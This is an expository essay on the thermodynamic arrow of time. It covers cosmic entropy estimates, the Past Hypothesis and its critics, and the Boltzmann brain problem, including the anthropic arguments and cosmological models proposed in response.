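The early universe does not look like a low-entropy state. The cosmic microwave background, light released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, comes from a hot gas whose temperature varied by only about one part in 100,000. A gas that uniform in a closed box would be practically in equilibrium.

Because of gravity, matter spread evenly on a large scale is far from equilibrium, and clumping raises the total entropy. When a cloud of gas held together by its own gravity settles to half its former radius, its gravitational energy doubles in magnitude. The kinetic energy needed to balance it also doubles, and so does the temperature. Each particle now has an eighth of the room it had but about 2.8 times the range of velocities, so the gas loses about 1.04k of entropy per particle. Only half of the energy released heats the gas. The other half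 leaves as radiation, which adds more entropy to colder surroundings than the gas has lost. The cloud grows hotter as it gives off heat, so temperature differences increase instead of evening out.

The smoothness of the early universe only partly explains the arrow of time. Gryb and Friederich (2025), in *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*, point out that most of the entropy that drives processes on Earth comes from nuclear fusion in stars, and that gravitational collapse mainly serves to ignite this fusion. A few minutes after the Big Bang, nuclei were fusing everywhere, but the universe expanded so fast that it cooled before most of the hydrogen could turn into helium, which left fuel for stars. A smooth universe that had cooled slowly enough would have used up the hydrogen before any stars formed.

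### The numbers

Physicists can estimate the entropy of the early universe from the radiation that remains today because, as Callender (2004) notes in *Measures, Explanations and the Past*, the expansion itself does not change entropy. Space holds about 411 background photons per cubic centimetre, each contributing about 3.6k of entropy, and the observable universe has a volume of roughly 3.6 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres. The photons therefore contribute about 5 × 10⁸⁹ k, and background neutrinos add about as much again, for a total near 10⁹⁰ k. This total excludes any contribution from gravity, which has no agreed general formula but is usually taken to be negligible when matter is smoothly distributed.

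Black holes hold most of the universe's entropy today. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so the one at the centre of our galaxy, at about four million solar masses, has more entropy than all the radiation in the observable universe. Earlier estimates put the total between 10¹⁰² k and 10¹⁰³ k. Egan and Lineweaver set out to improve on these in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (2009), and their figure for black holes, as reported in *Biocosmology* (2022), is 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k. Roger Penrose had estimated only 10¹⁰¹ k because he treated our galaxy's black hole as typical, but most of the entropy is in much rarer black holes of around a billion solar masses. The total could be higher still if there are very massive black holes left over from the early universe, which *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) finds could contribute more entropy than everything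 else.

The maximum possible entropy is far higher than these values. Egan and Lineweaver cite an upper limit of about 10¹²³ k. *Gibbons-Hawking Entropy and BMN Strings* (2025) gives about 10¹²² k for the cosmic horizon, the boundary beyond which light sent out now will never reach us, and notes that packing all the matter inside it into one black hole would give a comparable figure. That paper includes the horizon's entropy in the universe's present total, which would put the universe near its maximum already. Discussions of the arrow of time usually leave the horizon's entropy out of the comparison.

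In 1989, Penrose converted the gap between the early universe's entropy and the maximum possible entropy into a probability. Since S = k log W, a maximum of 10¹²³ k corresponds to a phase-space volume of about e to the power 10¹²³. The early macrostate's volume, e to the power 10⁹⁰, is so much smaller that dividing by it barely changes the exponent. The chance of picking a beginning like ours at random is therefore about 1 in 10 to the power 10¹²³, which Penrose illustrated with a drawing of the Creator aiming a very fine pin. The present state, with an entropy of 10¹⁰⁴ k, would get practically the same figure, because 10¹⁰⁴ is also negligible beside 10¹²³. Callender has reservations about the calculation because it uses a formula for black hole entropy instead of Boltzmann's count of microstates, but he agrees that any calculation with the standard measure will make the beginning extremely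 unlikely.

### Is the hypothesis well defined, and does it reach small systems?

The philosopher of physics John Earman objected in 2006 that the Past Hypothesis is "not even false". Defining Boltzmann entropy requires a way to measure volumes of microstates, and nobody knows the right measure in general relativity, where the geometry of space is a variable. Gryb and Friederich illustrate the difficulty with inflation, a proposed burst of extremely rapid expansion in the first instants of the universe. Estimates of its probability in models far simpler than the real universe differ by up to 85 orders of magnitude, depending on the measure.

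A defender of the hypothesis can place the condition later, at the time of the microwave background, about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, when matter was an ordinary gas whose smoothness has been observed. That makes the hypothesis definite enough to use, but the retrodiction problem still applies to everything earlier, including the minutes in which the first helium formed. Earman's objection therefore counts heavily against Penrose's figure and against any exact statement about the first moment, but much less against the claim that the universe was once far from equilibrium.

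Winsberg raises a different difficulty with the example of a picnic cooler. Someone half fills it with lukewarm water, adds a tray of ice and shuts the lid. The Past Hypothesis may guarantee that the entropy of the universe rises, but entropy could easily fall inside the cooler while rising by more elsewhere. To predict that the ice will melt, Albert needs the cooler's own microstates to be equally probable when the lid shuts.

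Winsberg argues that Albert runs into trouble if he assumes that an even distribution over the universe's permitted microstates carries over to its parts. If it always did, it would also carry over when the ice is half melted, and the false retrodiction would return. Requiring the cooler's microstate to be compatible with a low-entropy Big Bang would not help, because the ice and water interacted with their surroundings for billions of years and could have ended up in any microstate. If the principle applies only until a system becomes isolated, Albert would have to return to Reichenbach's branch systems.

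Winsberg moves too quickly from what is possible to what is probable. Even if every microstate of the half-melted ice is compatible with the Past Hypothesis, they need not all be equally probable given the hypothesis. Albert's distribution over initial microstates, together with the laws, fixes a probability for each later microstate of the cooler, and nearly all of that probability should belong to histories in which someone tipped in a full tray of ice. Winsberg is still right that there is a gap in the derivation. Nobody has derived from a condition on the Big Bang that the contents of a cooler are evenly distributed when the lid shuts, so that step remains a reasonable conjecture.

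### Does the beginning need an explanation?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the low entropy of the early universe plainly needs explaining. In a 2002 argument quoted by Callender, Price imagines astronomers discovering that the universe is collapsing towards a Big Crunch, with its forces so delicately balanced that matter will end up spread almost perfectly evenly. Everyone would demand an explanation, yet this is our own universe described in the opposite direction of time. Price calls it a temporal double standard to demand an explanation in one case and not the other. In *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, Price (2026) finds the same mistake in the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who accepted "anti-chance" at the beginning of time but mocked any theory that broke the second law. Statistics show that entropy will rise only if nothing constrains it to fall, and something evidently does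 constrain it to fall towards the past.

Callender avoids the double standard because he would not try to explain a special final state either. In *There is no Puzzle about the Low-Entropy Past* (2004), he imagines a demon who reveals that all 49 of the world's Imperial Fabergé eggs will be in your sock drawer at the last moment of the universe. Whatever you do to prevent this, coincidences keep bringing them back. He grants that the Past Hypothesis is much stranger than this, but asks what could explain it. He argues that an earlier state of still lower entropy would be even more improbable. Following David Hume, he adds that a general principle about how universes begin would be untestable because we have only one universe to observe.

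He adds that the Past Hypothesis may qualify as a law. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, the laws are the axioms of the true description of the world that best combines simplicity with strength. The Past Hypothesis seems a good candidate because it is short and accounts for so much of thermodynamics. *Does the Best System Need the Past Hypothesis?* disputes this, while granting for the sake of argument that the hypothesis supports retrodiction and applies to small systems.

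Shenker and Baras, in *Calling for Explanation*, conclude that Price and Callender mostly talk past each other, because they mean different things when they say a fact "calls for explanation". That seems fair. Callender denies that improbability alone obliges anyone to explain the initial state, but he leaves physicists free to look for a theory that does without it, and he would have no reason to reject one that had independent evidence.

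The physicist Sean Carroll has been looking for a theory that explains why the early universe had low entropy. In the *Arrow of Time FAQ* (Preposterous Universe, 2007), he rejects the idea that a low-entropy beginning is simply natural, because under reversible laws whatever is natural at one end of time should be natural at the other. Elsewhere on Preposterous Universe, he observes that we would call whichever end had lower entropy the past, so a theory needs to explain why the two ends differ at all.

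Carroll and Jennifer Chen proposed an answer in *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time* (2004), in which entropy has no maximum. A particle moving freely through infinite space gives the idea. Its distance r from a fixed point obeys

r² = b² + v²t²

where v is its speed and b its closest approach, at time t = 0. The distance grows without limit in both directions of time, and nobody needs a special hypothesis to explain why it was once small. In Carroll and Chen's model, a universe in almost any state expands and empties out towards both past and future. Even nearly empty space fluctuates, and very rarely a small patch of it begins to inflate and becomes a new universe. Each new universe starts out smooth, with low entropy, and adds to the total as it develops. Those on either side of the starting state have opposite arrows of time.

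The model treats both directions of time alike, as Price demands. But it relies on quantum effects of gravity for which there is no established theory, so the rate at which new universes form is unknown. And if the volume of microstates is infinite, probability cannot be spread uniformly over it, so it is unclear what "almost any state" means.

Gryb and Friederich try to do without the Past Hypothesis in a similar way. They argue that the overall size of the universe is unobservable, since there is nothing outside it to measure it against, and that two states differing only in size are therefore the same. Removing size from the description adds a friction-like term to the equations, though the laws remain reversible. Liouville's theorem no longer holds for the reduced description, so there is no fixed phase-space volume by which to judge the early universe improbable.

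One of Gryb and Friederich's models consists of point masses attracting one another under Newton's law, with non-negative total energy. The moment of inertia, a measure of the system's overall size, falls to a single minimum and then rises, much like r² for the free particle. They call this minimum a Janus point, a term from the physicist Julian Barbour. Matter there is typically smooth and becomes more clumped in both directions of time away from it, so observers on either side would find a smooth universe in their past. In a second model, of a uniform expanding universe, the expansion rate starts out enormous and falls steadily, which is what preserved the hydrogen.

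How smooth matter is at the Janus point depends on the measure chosen for the space of states. One measure makes matter completely uniform there, while another makes it only nearly uniform. Gryb and Friederich concede that the location of the Janus point is also partly a matter of convention. Their models contain only point masses and a uniform field. These models may make a smooth early universe unsurprising, but they do not yet explain why the molecules of an ice cube should be typical of their macrostate when the ice starts melting and not when it is half melted.

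## Random fluctuations, Boltzmann brains and anthropic reasoning

Boltzmann introduced his fluctuation hypothesis at the end of an 1895 paper, *On certain Questions of the Theory of Gases*, and credited it to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz". He assumed that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and always will be. Any particular part of it is very unlikely to be far from equilibrium, but the more parts there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is. If the universe is large enough, a region as orderly as ours probably exists somewhere, so the hypothesis does not require the universe to have had a special beginning.

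Boltzmann took the idea further in his 1897 reply to Zermelo. He proposed that the universe is in equilibrium except for regions about the size of our galaxy, which depart from it for a time that is short compared with the age of the universe. Entropy falls in these regions as often as it rises, so the universe as a whole has no direction of time, just as space has no up or down. People on Earth still call the direction towards the planet's centre "down", and living beings in such a region would likewise call the direction of lower entropy "the past". They would always find that their world started in an improbable state. Boltzmann dismissed the possible objection that a vast dead universe is a wasteful way to explain a small living part of it. He recalled someone who refused to believe that the sun was 20 million miles away because there could not be so much space with so little life in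 it.

Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, calls the fluctuation hypothesis arguably the first use of the anthropic principle in modern science. Anthropic reasoning takes into account that observers can find themselves only where observers can exist. It explains well enough why we don't live in a region at equilibrium, where no observer could exist. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why our past had far lower entropy than the existence of observers requires.

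### Why selecting for observers is not enough

If an isolated system explores all its microstates evenly, it spends time in each macrostate in proportion to the macrostate's volume W. In units where k = 1, W is e^S. The probability of finding the system with an entropy ΔS below its maximum is therefore

P(ΔS) ∝ e^(−ΔS)

For example, suppose a box holds a gas of 100 molecules, and life can exist whenever ten particular molecules are in the left half, wherever the other 90 are. The ten are all there by chance one time in 1,024, and all 100 are there about one time in 10³⁰. The other 90 are therefore also on the left in only about one in 10²⁷ of the cases where life is possible. An observer in this gas should expect to find those 90 spread throughout the box.

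The astronomer Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that, if the fluctuation hypothesis were true, a universe containing mathematical physicists would at any date be as disorganised as their existence allows. Richard Feynman made the same point to first-year students at Caltech. If the world is a fluctuation, he argued, then whenever we look at a new part of it, we should find it mixed up. Instead, astronomers keep finding more stars and galaxies. Feynman concluded that the order around us is left over from the conditions in which the universe started.

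Given Egan and Lineweaver's estimate of the universe's entropy today, a fluctuation that reaches the early state is less probable than one that stops at the present state by a factor of about e to the power 3 × 10¹⁰⁴. If the fluctuation hypothesis is true, entropy is almost certainly at its minimum now, and the Big Bang almost certainly never happened. This is the same retrodiction problem, but here it follows from a cosmological theory.

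In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo argued that if all we require is an intelligent observer, the most common kind will be the smallest departure from equilibrium that qualifies. That might be what physicists call a Boltzmann brain, a lone brain surrounded by thermal radiation, with memories of a life that never took place.

On Earth, brains are far more likely to arise by natural selection than by chance. Evolution there runs on sunlight and thus depends on the low entropy of the early universe. In a universe at equilibrium, however, chance would first have to produce the planet and its sun, which is far less likely than producing a brain alone.

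Carroll points out that most fluctuations look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time around their point of lowest entropy. A brain left in empty space would freeze and slowly disintegrate, so a Boltzmann brain would usually form slowly, by the same process in reverse. Loschmidt's reversed gas would arise by itself given enough time.

### Counting brains

Whether Boltzmann brains outnumber ordinary observers depends almost entirely on how long the universe lasts. Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each about the size of the region we can observe. Universe A lasts 10¹⁸ seconds, roughly the present age of ours. Universe B lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds, about the time a system with the maximum entropy of our universe would take to return close to its starting state.

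Both contain the same number of ordinary observers, because these live only in the aftermath of the Big Bang. If Earth is the only inhabited planet, the total is at least 10¹¹, the number of people who have lived so far. For an upper limit, Carroll allows 10¹⁰⁰ observers per star, in case advanced civilisations simulate huge numbers of them. With about 10²⁴ stars, that gives 10¹²⁴ observers.

To estimate the rate for brains, he assumes that the far future contains only a thin thermal gas, mostly of photons, with an energy of about 10⁻³³ electronvolts per particle. A working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, or about a gram of matter, which is equivalent to roughly 6 × 10³² electronvolts. Supplying that energy uses up nearly 10⁶⁶ gas particles. Each contributed about one unit of entropy, so ΔS is about 10⁶⁶ and brains form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶). This rate is so small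 that the choice of units for time and volume makes no practical difference.

| | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime in seconds | 10¹⁸ | e^(10¹²²) |
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | practically 0 | about e^(10¹²²) |

In universe A, the volume and lifetime together multiply the rate by only about 10¹⁰⁰, so the result is still practically zero. In universe B, the exponent is 10¹²² − 10⁶⁶, which is effectively 10¹²². Nobody knows exactly what it takes to be an observer, but even if a brain needed a thousand times as much matter, ΔS would be 10⁶⁹ and brains would dominate universe B just as completely.

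The count depends on the rule that probability follows the volume of microstates. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that comparing numbers of states, without considering how the universe evolves, cannot motivate the problem. Brains are clumps of matter, and states that contain them may be more likely where gravity has already produced stars and planets. This is a fair objection to counting all possible states of the universe, but it is weaker against Carroll's estimate, which concerns a gas that has already reached equilibrium and stays there for a very long time.

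### Are we typical observers?

The usual argument against theories like universe B is short. If we lived in universe B, we would almost certainly be Boltzmann brains. We are not, so we do not live there. In terms of Bayes's theorem, each theory's prior probability is multiplied by the probability of our data if the theory is true, which the argument takes to be the fraction of observers who are ordinary:

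P(data | theory) = N_ord / (N_ord + N_brain)

This is close to 1 for universe A and about e^(−10¹²²) for universe B. Hardly any prior preference for universe B could outweigh a ratio this large.

The formula relies on the self-sampling assumption, which says that we should reason as if we had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. The rival self-indication assumption says that we should reason as if picked from all possible observers, which favours theories with more observers. It multiplies each theory's prior by N_ord + N_brain, which cancels the denominator in the formula and leaves N_ord. Since N_ord is the same for both universes, the argument against universe B disappears.

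Self-indication has a serious problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated with a "presumptuous philosopher". If two theories predict no Boltzmann brains, but one predicts a trillion times as many ordinary observers as the other, someone who accepts self-indication must favour that theory by a trillion to one before anyone has made an astronomical observation.

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki showed that self-sampling can also justify too much confidence. Suppose biochemists conclude that there is a 50% chance of life in Jupiter's atmosphere, and that if it exists it must include 10¹² intelligent Jovians. If the Jovians exist, a randomly chosen observer in the solar system has only a 0.8% chance of being one of the roughly 8 billion humans, compared with 100% if they don't. By self-sampling, the fact that we are human cuts the probability of Jovians from 50% to about 0.8%, which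 is an unreasonable amount to learn about Jupiter without observing it.

Hartle and Srednicki propose that a cosmological theory should come with an explicit probability distribution over which of its observers we might be. One could then combine universe B with a distribution that gives Boltzmann brains zero weight, and the combination would fit our data. Carroll objects that this distribution depends on whether an observer is a fluctuation, which no observer can check. Some fluctuations include a whole room, or a telescope receiving what looks like ancient radiation, and the people in them have the same evidence as we do.

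Carroll prefers Radford Neal's rule that we should use all our data, including apparent memories, and treat ourselves as equally likely to be any observer with exactly those data. The Jovians are then not a problem, because we already know from our data that we are not Jovians. But universe B probably contains an immense number of fluctuated observers with exactly my data and at most one ordinary one. Feynman's test of looking again does not help either, because in universe B nearly everyone who remembers checking that the stars are still there is also a fluctuation.

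This objection to the usual argument is convincing because our data consist of the appearance of an orderly world and don't include the claim that we are not Boltzmann brains. Universe B would contain that appearance many times over. It may even be more likely than universe A to contain someone with exactly my data, since nearly every possible brain state occurs there eventually.

### Cognitive instability

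Carroll still thinks we should reject universe B, but for a different reason. We believe cosmological theories because of experiments, observations and calculations that we know about through records and memories. If universe B is real, the records and memories of nearly everyone with our data arose by chance and are not evidence about its laws. Anyone who came to believe in universe B would therefore lose their reasons for believing in it. Following Albert, Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning that it could be true but nobody could be justified in believing it.

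He concludes that we should give such theories a prior probability of zero or nearly zero. He admits that this does not show they are false, and defends the choice partly on pragmatic grounds. The step from "nobody could justifiably believe this" to "this is almost certainly not so" is the weakest in his argument. The argument is more persuasive as advice to cosmologists to regard a theory with this consequence as unfinished.

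Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, argue that instability defeats one argument for the brain hypothesis and leaves the hypothesis itself untouched. Let R be the claim that our records are reliable, and F the claim that we are a fluctuation. Reliable records support the laws of physics, and the standard argument derives F from those laws, so P(F | R) is near 1. But if F is true our records are probably worthless, so P(R | F) is near 0. By Bayes's theorem,

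P(R) / P(F) = P(R | F) / P(F | R)

If the two conditional probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, P(R) can be at most about 1%, so someone who accepts both figures cannot also trust the records. They must give up one of these three beliefs, but the algebra does not determine which, and it does not show that F is false.

They trace the trouble to a usually unstated choice about the moments at which the universe's entropy is taken as known. They model that entropy as a random process that behaves the same way in both directions of time, and the model gives probabilities for the past only once those moments are specified. If we specify only today's entropy, it almost certainly rises in both directions from now, which is the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. Specifying only the entropy at the Big Bang gives the Past Hypothesis. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and no law of physics determines which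 moment to use.

One could equally well suppose that the universe fluctuated into its state of the year 1000, complete with ruins and chronicles of events that never happened, and has evolved normally since. This version is not cognitively unstable, because every physics experiment took place after 1000 and its records are reliable. Cognitive instability therefore cannot be the only reason for rejecting fluctuations. A better reason to reject this one is that it treats all evidence of earlier times as a coincidence, including fossils and the light that was already on its way from distant stars. But someone who supposed that the universe fluctuated into its present state could dismiss our evidence for the last thousand years in the same way.

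Wolpert and colleagues argue that good Bayesian reasoning should use every entropy value we have strong reason to believe, which means both today's and the Big Bang's. If today's entropy is close to what a universe relaxing since the Big Bang should have reached, the ordinary second law still holds. If it is well below that, entropy probably overshot its present value and has recently been falling. They add that the Past Hypothesis uses evidence at least as selectively as the brain hypothesis, because we know today's entropy more directly than the early universe's. This criticism applies to the Past Hypothesis as they define it, but not to Albert's use of it, which also takes the present macrostate into account.

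They are right that neither mechanics nor present data can settle the question without some prior assumption about which records to trust. They do not argue for or against the Boltzmann brain hypothesis. Carroll never claimed to have disproved it, so the remaining disagreement is about whether cosmologists may count a theory's instability against it from the outset.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the number of Boltzmann brains in a theory is irrelevant to whether we should accept it. If we treat all pasts compatible with our present experience as equally probable, we will conclude that we are probably Boltzmann brains even if the universe contains none. If we start instead with a general preference for simple patterns, we will trust our memories even in a universe full of brains. The first point is good, though the ice cube example already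 illustrated it without cosmology. The second resembles Hartle and Srednicki's proposal, since it makes us confident that we are ordinary observers without any evidence that distinguishes us from Boltzmann brains. Its advantage is that a preference for simplicity has other uses and was not devised to exclude brains.

Markus Müller takes a more radical position in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a debate with Kelvin McQueen, who argues the opposite side. Müller treats an observer as an abstract pattern of information that has no location in any world. On his view, what the observer experiences next depends only on that pattern and a universal rule of induction, so the number of copies of the observer in the universe is irrelevant. This removes the Boltzmann brain problem but requires denying that the external world is fundamental.

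### Can empty space make a brain?

For most of the twentieth century cosmologists had no reason to worry about universe B, because they expected the universe either to collapse long before a brain could form by chance or to expand until there was no matter left to make one. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a small constant energy. If so, the universe will expand forever and approach a state called de Sitter space, in which a horizon surrounds every observer at a distance of roughly 10¹⁰ light years. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that such a horizon gives empty space a temperature, here about 10⁻³³ electronvolts. The standard model of cosmology may therefore describe something very close to Boltzmann's eternal universe in equilibrium.

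Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argue that nothing actually fluctuates in the vacuum of de Sitter space, even though it has a temperature. Physicists use "quantum fluctuation" for several different things, including variation in measurement results and actual change over time. An electron in an atom has no exact position, so measurements of its position will vary even if the atom is prepared afresh in the same state each time. Without measurement, that state can stay the same forever, and measuring it requires a device that is itself out of equilibrium. The de Sitter vacuum is also a stationary quantum state, and it contains no measuring devices. A Boltzmann brain would require an actual process in which entropy falls over time, and on their account no such process occurs in this vacuum.

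Their argument relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and on a particular view of what it means for something to happen in a quantum state. Seth Lloyd has shown that even a stationary state can be divided into consistent histories in which many events occur. If those histories count as real, Boltzmann brains form in almost any cosmology, even one whose empty space has zero temperature.

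The argument also assumes that space settles into the vacuum. The entropy of the cosmic horizon, about 10¹²², suggests that the region inside it has only about e^(10¹²²) independent quantum states. If these are all the states the universe has, a quantum version of Poincaré's theorem applies, and the universe can never settle there permanently. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind concluded in 2002 that the standard cosmological model would then be unacceptable.

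Vacuum decay could also solve the problem if it happened before Boltzmann brains could form. A bubble of lower-energy space would appear and expand at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Because the space between bubbles keeps growing, at least one bubble would have to form in each horizon-sized volume roughly every 10 billion years. Even at that rate, Carroll puts the chance of one reaching Earth during a hundred-year lifetime at 10⁻⁸.

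Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani (2026), in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe*, accept a finite number of quantum states and look for a universe that returns to its beginning before many brains have formed. In quantum mechanics, each energy level has a phase that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. If the differences between levels are all whole-number multiples of some small energy ω, every phase is back in position, relative to the others, after a time

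T = 2π/ω

in units where the reduced Planck constant is 1. The universe then repeats exactly. The Kac ring avoids the usual statistics in the same way: it is all black again after 10,000 steps, although balls coloured at random would all be black only about once in 10³⁰¹⁰ tries.

To test the idea, they simulated a system with 111 independent quantum states, divided into macrostates of sizes 1, 10 and 100. The system started in the smallest macrostate. Its entropy quickly rose to near the maximum, stayed there with minor dips, and fell back to zero at the end of each cycle. In a universe like this, the point of lowest entropy would be a Big Bang, and observers on either side of it would regard it as being in their past.

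Carroll and colleagues use the number of Boltzmann brains to limit the cycle length, T. If brains form at a rate of e^(−10⁶⁶), ordinary observers outnumber them only if T is less than about e^(10⁶⁶). They get a lower limit of about 10¹⁰ years by assuming that ω is no larger than the energy of a photon with a horizon-sized wavelength. If ω were instead some ordinary energy divided by the number of quantum states, the cycle would last about e^(10¹²²), and brains would dominate, as in universe B.

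The model still lacks a way to translate its quantum states into space and matter. It also needs energy levels that fit together exactly and a starting state of extremely low entropy. The paper's answer to why the universe should have either is "We have no idea." The model allows Boltzmann's eternal universe only by assuming something very like the Past Hypothesis.
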